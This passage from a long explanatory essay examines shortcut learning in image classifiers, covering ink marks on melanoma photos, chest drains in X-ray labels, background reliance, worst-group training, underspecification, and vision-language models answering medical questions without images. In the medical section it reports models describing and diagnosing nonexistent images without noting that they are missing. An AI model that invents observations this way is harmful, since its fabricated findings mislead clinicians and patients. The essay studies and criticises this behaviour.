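If ink was more common on melanomas, the network's inference was sound by the Bayes-optimal test. A dermatologist who saw ink around a mole would also guess that a colleague had found it suspicious. But in the experiment, the researchers marked every lesion, so the ink gave no information about which ones were dangerous.

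Researchers have sometimes kept marked images since then. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a 2021 study, kept them because all its lesions were melanomas that needed removal, so a network could not use ink to tell melanomas from benign moles. The study acknowledged that doctors might mark thicker melanomas more often, in which case ink could still help a network identify the invasive ones.

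### How much care the developers took

The pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy to avoid a risk they could not measure. They were partly lucky, because the rule-learning program happened to reveal the asthma pattern before a clinical trial. But they also reasoned well when they took one dangerous rule as a sign that there might be others, and the later findings on chest pain and lung disease support that inference.

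The NIH dataset is harder to judge, because a label can be accurate and still mislead. A lung may remain collapsed after a doctor inserts a drain, so "pneumothorax" can be the correct label for that image, but the dataset had no label for drains. Releasing it for research was useful, and a developer who used it to build a tool for finding untreated patients would bear most of the responsibility for checking that it suited the purpose. That check takes little work. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students with no experience of medical images label the Stanford X-rays until they had 300 collapsed lungs with drains. Because the tool could miss a possibly fatal condition, selling it without a similar check would be negligent under the Hand formula, at least after Oakden-Rayner's group had published its results.

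The company behind the melanoma classifier had a product on the market before Winkler's group published its test. Marking the skin before surgery is routine, so a reasonable developer could have foreseen that some users would submit images of marked skin. The company could have photographed about a hundred moles with and without ink, or counted how often ink appeared in its training images. If it did neither and gave no warning about ink, a court could well find that it breached its duty of care.

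An injured patient would find causation harder to prove, because a doctor who has already marked a mole for removal will probably remove it whatever the network's output. It would be more worrying if the network underrated melanomas that nobody has marked. The study offers only weak evidence of this, since the network missed one of 23 unmarked melanomas and none of the marked ones.

### Whether a clinician could have given warning

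In all three cases, it would have helped to ask clinicians which patients get different treatment before anyone knows the outcome, and what signs that treatment leaves in the records or images. If the pneumonia researchers had instead asked whether asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, the doctors would have said yes, and nobody would have learned that the data showed the opposite. The doctors explained the pattern only after the program had produced the rule.

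If asked, a radiologist would almost certainly have mentioned chest drains, and a dermatologist would probably have mentioned ink. The pneumonia doctors might have thought of asthma, though perhaps not of chest pain. But a clinician could not have said how strongly a network would rely on any of these cues without testing it. Kooi recommends asking a clinician to look for patterns in a model's false positives and false negatives, which is how the problem with drains was discovered.

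Boland and colleagues cite evidence that models can also use heart monitor cables to predict atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Doctors monitor the heart for many reasons, so a radiologist might not think of the cables as a clue to this condition.

Researchers still have to account for the effects of treatment on these datasets. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that the NIH data includes positive labels on images taken after treatment, which affects how to interpret a model's detection rate. The paper therefore repeats its main test on another collection, in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

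Some researchers now report results separately for patients with and without medical devices. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, published in August 2026, did this for software that looks for abnormal patches in the lungs. On its own, the version tuned to miss as few cases as possible detected 100% of cases with devices and 96.7% of those without. People reading the X-rays without the software did worse when devices were present, detecting 78.4% of cases compared with 90.2%. The software may have treated the devices as a sign of illness, or the devices may have interfered less with its detection than with people's. Comparing how often it raised false alarms on healthy lungs with and without devices would help show which.

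## Object classifiers that rely on the background

A radiologist could have identified chest drains as a likely shortcut, but anyone can see that the most likely shortcut in ordinary photographs is the background. A classifier can often guess an object from its surroundings, as with the cows on grass. People use the same clue, so it is harder to decide when a classifier is wrong to rely on it.

### Wildlife cameras at new locations

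Biologists count wild animals with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 camera-trap images from 20 sites in the American Southwest to test whether a network could recognise familiar species in unfamiliar places. They trained it to distinguish 15 kinds of animal in pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures from those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. It was wrong 19% of the time at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

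Each site had its own mix of species and a background that hardly changed. A network that recognised the site could therefore narrow down the animal, much as the pneumonia detector narrowed down the diagnosis by recognising the hospital. To reduce the influence of the background, Beery and colleagues trained another network on pictures cropped to the animal. Its error rate was 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, a gap about half the 22 percentage points found without cropping. The background probably explains part of the failure at new sites, and differences in lighting, camera and viewing angle may explain some of the rest.

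Training on all the cropped images from the same places, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Programs that only had to find the animal, not identify it, worked much better at new sites. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) built on this by combining a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled images from the new region.

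### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

The camera-trap study compared places that differed in many ways, while Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed the background directly. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, and separated the objects from their backgrounds.

The researchers first removed the objects and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this success may have come from traces of the object's size, because each object had been covered with a rectangle. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the images with covered objects.

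They then pasted objects onto new backgrounds. To control for damage from the cutting and pasting, they compared objects on a background from another image of the same class with objects on a background from a random class. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes, and by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

Finally, the group searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, since only one of many possible backgrounds had to succeed. With the most misleading insect background, the network misclassified 52% of non-insect objects.

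More accurate networks got more information from backgrounds, but swapped backgrounds misled them less. Xiao and colleagues reduced dependence on the background further by training on objects with random backgrounds. A network trained this way scored only 15% on backgrounds alone, and it was 17 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network when the backgrounds were random. It did somewhat worse on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

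### Background reliance in 2025 and 2026

Those scores are for networks from 2018 and 2020, and newer models are more accurate but still depend on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 image models, including several trained on captioned pictures. They removed the original object from 1,137 scenes and pasted in others. Accuracy fell steadily as the pasted object became less similar to the original, and was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar. When shown the scenes with no object pasted in, six representative models correctly named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

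The researchers measured similarity with the internal weights of image classifiers. When they used distances based on word meanings instead, the curves looked different, so the steady decline depends partly on using the classifiers' own measure of similarity. Some backgrounds, mostly human surroundings, even made unrelated objects easier to recognise.

Bersch and colleagues also examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. The right class was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A simple rule for sometimes choosing the second-ranked answer corrected 4,277 of them but made 456 correct answers wrong. The group tuned the rule on the same images, so it might do less well on others. Even so, the network had evidently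 detected many of the objects it misclassified.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have a similar weakness. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. They kept the pictures and the correct answers but changed the objects so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. For a picture of a baseball field, for example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat. They scored the models with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a model misses objects or reports absent ones. GPT-5, from OpenAI, dropped from 100 to 61, and three other models from at least 96 to about 58. Guessing would score about 50.

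Fifty questions is a small sample, and the new objects may have been harder to see as well as less expected. On a larger set of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. It missed 29% of the objects that were present and reported 11% of those that were absent. Li and colleagues had chosen objects that took up less of the picture than most others in it, but size does not explain the whole effect, because GPT-5 found only 84% of the large objects, compared with 94% on an ordinary test. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

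Other objects in a scene can mislead a model too. *Stranger Things* (2026) calls this typicality bias and proposes choosing training images to reduce it without lowering overall accuracy. A fall in accuracy is imperfect evidence that a model relies on context. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that some of the errors may be confusions between similar classes, unrelated to the background.

### When the scene is good evidence

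Using the background is often sensible because certain objects tend to appear in certain scenes, and people use it too. In *Perceiving Real-World Scenes* (1972), Irving Biederman briefly showed people photographs of scenes and asked them to identify one object in each. They did worse when he had cut up and rearranged the rest of the scene. In *The role of context in object recognition* (2007), Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba give the example of a blurred street scene in which the same smudge looks like a car when it lies flat and a pedestrian when it stands upright.

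How much the background should count depends on how clearly the object is visible. Suppose cows are 50 times as common as camels in photographs of green pastures. In a blurred photograph of a pasture, an animal's shape is twice as likely if it is a camel. The odds that it is a camel are

2 × (1/50) = 1 to 25

so "cow" is the better answer. In a sharp photograph, the hump and neck might be 1,000 times as likely if the animal is a camel. The odds are then

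1,000 × (1/50) = 20 to 1

and "camel" is the better answer, although the pasture counts just as heavily against it as before. A classifier that answers "cow" to both photographs has given the pasture too much weight in the second.

People can usually recognise an object against an unusual background, such as a cow on a beach, if they have a clear view and a moment to look. Xiao and colleagues concluded that their networks relied on backgrounds more than people do, reasoning that people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs, but they did not test any people. Li and colleagues checked 300 of their questions by hand and found errors in 2%, which suggests that people could usually tell whether the object was there. This is weak evidence about ordinary viewers, because the checkers knew what to look for. Timed experiments would compare people and networks more fairly, as they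 have for images with small adversarial changes.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

A network may give the background too much weight because its training pictures contained no exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background, or because training made poor use of the exceptions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset with known exceptions, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appeared on an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appeared in a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

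The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A rule that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on pictures with the same mix as the training set, but it would get every waterbird on land wrong. This failure barely lowers average accuracy, because the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst.

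Ordinary training has the same blind spot. If pₖ is group k's share of the training pictures and Lₖ is the average loss in that group, ordinary training minimises

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄

Worst-group training instead minimises the largest of the four losses:

max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

The program gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so that their pictures have more effect on the parameters. Training requires a group label for each picture, but the finished network classifies new pictures without one. The researchers also tried simply sampling training pictures from all four groups equally often.

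| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised accuracy in the worst group by almost 28. It also worked on unaltered photographs. In a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people were men, and a model trained in the ordinary way recognised hair colour correctly in only 47.8% of the worst group. Worst-group training raised this to 88.9%.

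Changing the objective was not enough by itself. With standard settings, an ordinary network classified all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land correctly but only 60% of new ones, apparently because it had memorised the training pictures. Once a network has memorised the training set, its loss is close to zero in every group, so worst-group training has little left to correct. The researchers therefore added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which made memorising harder. With that penalty, worst-group training got 84.6% of the worst group right in the test, while ordinary training got only 21.3% because it fitted the common pictures at the expense of the rare ones.

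### Counterexamples that training underused

In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, even in the about 240 training pictures that show a bird on the "wrong" background. A learner that compared these pictures could have concluded that the background matters only when the bird is hard to identify. By the evidence test, it was therefore unsound to classify a clearly visible bird by its background. The two-clinic data in the earlier example also contained exceptions, but the clinic remained useful there because the diagnosis was often uncertain from the lungs alone.

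The ordinary network's errors can be defended as reasonable. It had fewer than 5,000 pictures from which to learn what separates gulls and pelicans from other birds, so it may have been uncertain about many of them, and the background was a good guide in those cases. Its higher average accuracy supports this defence, because ordinary training did better if the goal was to make the fewest errors on pictures like those in the training set. The worst-group network also had the advantage of labels showing which group each training picture belonged to. Its success shows that the pictures contained enough information to recognise most waterbirds on land, but not that a learner could have found that information without the group labels.

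The error is harder to excuse in developers, who choose whether to minimise the average loss or the worst group's, and whether to record the backgrounds. The records need not be perfect. For the celebrity portraits, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the person's sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant traits. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exact groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. The method added less than 5% to the training time. A developer who suspected that a model relied on the background could therefore have tested for the problem and reduced it with little extra training time. Reporting only the 97% average would have concealed a failure rate of more than a third in one group.

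### Simplicity bias

When several cues predict the label, training tends to favour the simplest one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong this tendency can be. They counted a cue as simpler if the boundary that best separates the two classes needs fewer straight pieces. The simplest cues need only one straight cut, while a cue on which the classes alternate in bands needs several pieces.

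In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and a network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate. But networks trained on the whole picture used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the pictures hardly changed their accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

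Preferring the simpler of two equally good cues is defensible, and scientists often do the same with theories. In another experiment, however, the simple cue was only 95% accurate, while several more complex cues were 100% accurate. The networks still relied entirely on the simple cue and made errors on about 5% of the test examples. They reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, so they were able to learn the complex ones. Ignoring a perfect cue in favour of a worse one fails the Bayes-optimal test.

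That second experiment used artificial numbers, and even the digit-and-vehicle pictures were composites. Morwani, Batra and colleagues explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers used such data because a "feature" is hard to define in natural images. Shah's group suggests that backgrounds are simple cues of this kind, which is plausible but unproven. The bias is clearly less extreme in photographs. Most of the networks that Xiao's group tested still recognised around 70% or more of objects on random backgrounds, which they could not have done using the background alone.

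### Underspecification

Sometimes the training data and the internal test do not determine which rule a network will learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from failures built into the data, as with the surgical ink on melanomas, where even the rule that scores best uses the misleading cue. But in many photographs the object alone is enough to identify the label, so a rule that ignores the background could score as well as one that uses it.

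The group trained 50 networks on ImageNet to see how much the choice between such rules can vary. The networks differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting parameters and the order of the training images. All 50 were about 75.9% accurate on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

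The researchers also used ObjectNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. On average, any two of the 50 networks gave different answers for 51% of its images, compared with 25% for ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. This is partly because ObjectNet is difficult. The networks were right only 26% of the time, and two wrong answers can easily differ. But the networks' accuracy also varied more than chance would explain, so some were consistently better than others at recognising objects in unusual conditions.

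The group found the same thing when it trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting values. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but differed markedly in reliability on images from a fifth type.

### Responsibility for the choice of rule

When two rules fit the data equally well, the data cannot justify learning one over the other. Which rule a network learns depends on its design, the loss function, the penalty on large parameters and even the random seed. People choose all of these, often for convenience, so the designers of a classifier that relies on the background cannot attribute that reliance to the data alone.

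Developers may still have been unable to foresee the failure, since nobody can tell from a random seed how a network will handle a cow on a beach. But they can find out by trying it, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for any behaviour that the standard test does not guarantee. Suppose a company sells software for sorting camera-trap pictures. Its customers will install cameras at sites the company has never seen, so failure there is an obvious risk. The company can test for it by keeping a few sites out of the training data, as Beery and colleagues did. Even if the worst harm is a miscounted bobcat population, the test costs so little that skipping it would be careless under the Hand formula.

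## General-purpose models that answer medical questions without the image

Vision-language models can often choose the right diagnosis without seeing the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured how often six general-purpose models do this. They mainly used two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, and the model has to pick one of several answers.

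### Taking away the image and changing the options

The researchers removed the images from 1,141 JAMA questions and 743 NEJM questions. They then repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some of these ask only "What is the diagnosis?" and list five diseases, so random guessing would get about 20% of them right. The table gives each model's accuracy (%) with the image and, after the arrow, without it.

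| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly even with images. Most JAMA scores hardly changed without the images, which fits the view of clinicians who reviewed the benchmark and judged the text sufficient for most of its questions. In the last column, four of the models scored well above 20%, which is more surprising because the text of those questions gives almost no clue to the answer.

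GPT-4o scored 3.4% there, the lowest score in the table, because it usually declined to answer, which was scored as an error. On JAMA, where the text was usually enough, it did about as well without images as with them. A careful doctor would also be roughly this selective about which questions to answer without the image.

Gu and colleagues next shuffled the answer options. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's did not change. The group concluded that models rely partly on the position of an answer. This evidence is weak, since GPT-5 got only ten fewer questions right. With the image, it got eight more right after shuffling, and the group attributed such gains partly to chance.

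Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. As the researchers swapped one, two, three and then all four for answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and finally 20.0%, which is chance. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the image makes unrelated diseases easy to rule out. GPT-5 therefore relied on the original wrong options to pick the right answer when it had no image.

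For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues also replaced the picture with one showing a disease listed among the wrong options. GPT-5 chose the new correct answer 51.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% accuracy on the original pictures. They treat the drop as a sign of shortcuts but acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the image, since it could hardly have chosen the new answer half the time otherwise.

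### Results for newer models

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests at Stanford on four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. These percentages include correct guesses. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% on it with images would keep about 71% of that score by guessing at random.

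The group's raw counts are more informative. On 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.9% and 49.2%, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 77.8% and 37.9%. Images therefore added 39.9 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, compared with 16.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's gain is larger than its score without images, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model's score without images exceeded the gain from adding them.

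Smaller and openly available models seem to gain less from the image. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of these models on six medical benchmarks. Average accuracy was 62.6% with everything supplied, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a model that accepts only text scored 55.3% on questions about X-rays and beat two models that accept images. It answered "yes" to about 93% of the questions about whether a finding was present, so its score depended heavily on how often "yes" was correct.

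### Inference, memory and invention

A model can answer questions about a medical image correctly by reasoning from the text alone. Gu and colleagues call it shortcut learning when a model diagnoses pneumonia from a productive cough and fever, but these symptoms are evidence of pneumonia, and doctors use them too. It is reasonable for a model to infer the most likely disease from them, as long as nobody presents the answer as a reading of the X-ray.

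The answer options can also reveal the correct answer. Whoever wrote the wrong options knew the right one and may have left patterns in them. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a hidden test set, it outscored every large model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had not seen the test questions, so it must have learned regularities in how people or programs wrote them. Using these regularities is Bayes-optimal in an exam that requires an answer, but useless in a clinic, where doctors do not choose from a prewritten list of diagnoses.

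Memory is harder to rule out for the NEJM questions, because many of them are publicly available online. Replacing the answer options does not show whether the model relied on memory or inference. A question that reads only "What is the diagnosis?" is recognisable mainly by its options, so changing them would defeat both. Recalling an answer involves no inference about a patient, and it breaks the first condition for trusting a test score, that the test examples be independent of the model.

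Most worryingly, the model may invent an image. Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions about pictures that did not exist. On average, the models answered more than 60% of them without expressing doubt or mentioning that the picture was missing. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

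An invented description cannot count as a reasonable inference, even if the diagnosis is right, because nobody observed what it describes. The missing image is itself evidence, and the models can sometimes use it, even if training taught them to expect an image with every question of this kind. *Hearsay* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude and a third model, found cases in which a model noted in its written explanation that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. In the condition where the patient's described background affected diagnoses most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses were of this kind.

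Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When the prompt mentioned a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time, but when it mentioned a "skin lesion", Claude always declined. Age and sex can affect the odds of a disease, so some of the differences in diagnosis between patients of different backgrounds could be defensible as estimates, though not as findings from an image.

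### Shortcuts inherited from a general model

Many developers of medical software start from a general model that someone else has trained. This model turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the developer trains a small classifier on these features. The general model usually learns without diagnostic labels. CLIP, for example, learned by matching pictures with their captions. A weakness in the features can affect every product built on them.

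In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed this with PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its features, using 2,597 NIH X-rays and 535 from Cohen's collection. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over ill and healthy patients, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly labeled 40% of the negative images from Cohen's collection as COVID-19.

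The researchers then examined why PubMedCLIP gave two X-rays similar features. Their method divides the similarity score among pairs of image regions. For the COVID-19 images they show, much of the score came from printed text. The general model had this reliance on text before anyone trained a classifier on it. This could plausibly explain the false alarms, because the positive and negative images in Cohen's collection both carried text.

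Ordinary photographs gave similar results. CLIP used a logo in the corner to match pictures of garbage trucks, and when the group put that logo on every truck picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such shortcuts mainly to the training method, which a developer who later uses the features for diagnosis did not choose. Text in a picture often helps to identify its caption, so a model trained to match pictures with captions learns to use it.

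### Encoding a cue and relying on it

*HERO* (2026), a paper on models for pathology (the study of tissue under a microscope), argues that any model built on a general model inherits whatever hospital or scanner information the general model stores. The later model does inherit that information, but it may not rely on it to answer. In its experiment with JPEG traces, Stojnić's group measured whether a model's features encode a cue separately from whether the model relies on it.

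A model's features can encode information that the model barely uses. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), simple classifiers identified the type of brain tumour with 84% to 89% accuracy from the features of scans that showed only the background. But when the researchers removed the background from the images given to fully trained tumour classifiers, accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. This encoding may not require training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the features of untrained networks also encode which site made a brain scan, because the signal is in the scan and the network passes it on.

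Pathology models encode the hospital strongly. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, could predict a sample's medical centre from its features more accurately than its cancer type. Zhang and Luber (2025), in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, tried to remove this information, in work that Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, later presented at a conference. They took 4,029 small images of two kinds of breast cancer from four hospitals and left the general model, UNI, unchanged. They then trained a small network to transform its features so as to minimise

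disease loss − λ × hospital loss

The minus sign rewards the network for making the hospital hard to identify, and λ sets the weight of that reward. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for distinguishing the cancers fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

So a classifier can tell these cancers apart with little information about the hospital. The result doesn't show whether the original classifier relied on that information, since a classifier that loses one cue may switch to another. Relying on it would also have helped little in this experiment, because Zhang and Luber had tried to balance the cancers across hospitals and kept only images that another model had already classified correctly with high confidence. In a dataset where most of one cancer came from one hospital, removing information about the hospital might have reduced performance far more.

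A larger fall in accuracy would also have been ambiguous. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) points out that erasing a patient's age from the features can reduce accuracy either because the classifier used age as a shortcut or because the disease changes the image in some of the same ways that ageing does. The paper separates these explanations by comparing ill and healthy patients of the same age and sex. Age cannot help to tell these patients apart, so if erasing it still reduces accuracy, the erasure has removed signs of the disease.

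Some direct evidence of reliance comes from pathology. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports that in de Jong's tests of ten models, the errors followed misleading similarities between samples from the same centre. How much a classifier relies on such a cue depends on the data used for the final task. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) varied how closely a misleading cue was associated with the diagnosis and found that reliance varied with it. A general model that is harmless in one hospital's product could therefore be dangerous in another's. Müller and Berens got the best results by both rebalancing the data and separating the cue from the features used for diagnosis.

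### Who should have tested

In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted general models and could confirm an independent external test in only 173 (24.5%).

The maker of the general model is best placed to test for missing images, because one test of only a few hundred questions protects every customer. It also knows, or can find out, whether benchmark questions were in the training data. Asadi and colleagues noticed that models acknowledged missing images more often in consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that other firms build on, and they infer that the apps have extra safeguards. If so, the makers foresaw the problem, and it would be hard to defend selling the unprotected version for medical use without a warning.

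Developers can also train models to decline to answer. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, GPT-5 declined 11.2% of the questions whose image was missing and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%, while the other models almost never did. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to decline when the image is blank or mismatched, and also measures how often they wrongly refuse a valid image. Both errors need measuring, because a model could avoid inventing images by refusing every question.

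Scoring a refusal as a wrong answer discourages this caution. Benchmark makers should at least publish how accurate models are without images, and they should test this without telling the models that the images are missing. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when Asadi's group told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a test that tells the model can miss part of the problem. Screening questions in advance is not enough either. The makers of MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark, had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 829 of its 1,730 questions without images.

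Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. But if three models guessed at random among five options, the procedure would still remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. Every model also answered the remaining questions wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its answer after seeing the image will be wrong again. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions of a microscopy benchmark, which is worse than guessing. The method can show that a benchmark is weak, but its scores are a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

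The firm that puts a model into clinical use can take the simplest precaution, which is to add a few lines of code that check for an image before requesting a diagnosis. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload and the system reports melanoma, the firm can hardly blame the model's maker alone. The firm should also make sure that if the model gives a diagnosis but notes that there was no image, its software does not discard the note.

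Both the company that makes the model and the one that deploys it have to be involved in testing for inherited shortcuts. The maker can find out what the features encode without choosing a diagnostic task, as Kauffmann's group did for PubMedCLIP, and tell its customers. Only the deploying company knows which hospitals its patients come from and how the disease is distributed among those hospitals. In the COVID-19 example, the deploying company would have found the 40% false-alarm rate by scoring each source separately, without access to PubMedCLIP's training data.

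## Small perturbations that change a classifier's answer

The changes in an adversarial example are usually too faint to see, unlike shortcut cues such as pastures and chest drains, and researchers still disagree about why they work. If the changes remove or reverse real evidence about the label, the network's answer may be a reasonable inference from the altered evidence. If they exploit an accident of one network's training, the error can't be defended in this way.

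### The discovery and the first explanations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing. They found such a change for every image and network they tried. They made one network label a set of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches, typically by changing pixel values by less than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

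On handwritten digits, tiny targeted changes reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that networks have blind spots, which they pictured as small "pockets" of images that random sampling hardly ever finds.

Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other designs, and even networks trained on separate examples. This is evidence against one suspected cause, overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. Networks with no training examples in common should not learn many of the same accidental details.

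Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. If the average size of a weight is m, the score changes by

ε × m × n

The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so the score typically changes by only about ε × m × √n if the weights are of similar size. For an image with 150,528 values, √n is about 388, so the attack moves the score about 388 times as far as the noise does. This helps explain why networks withstand heavy random noise but not tiny worst-case changes, a contrast that Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) stress in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*.

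Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly over short distances because designers build them from parts that are easy to train. Their attack changes every pixel value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction would increase the loss. It raised one deep network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4%.

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why the network gives weight to such faint patterns. The weights could be mistakes that better training should remove, or they may be there because the patterns help the network classify.

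### Why the best rule can depend on a thousand weak cues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which the most accurate rule is easy to attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose there are 1,000 independent cues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1. A single cue has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time.

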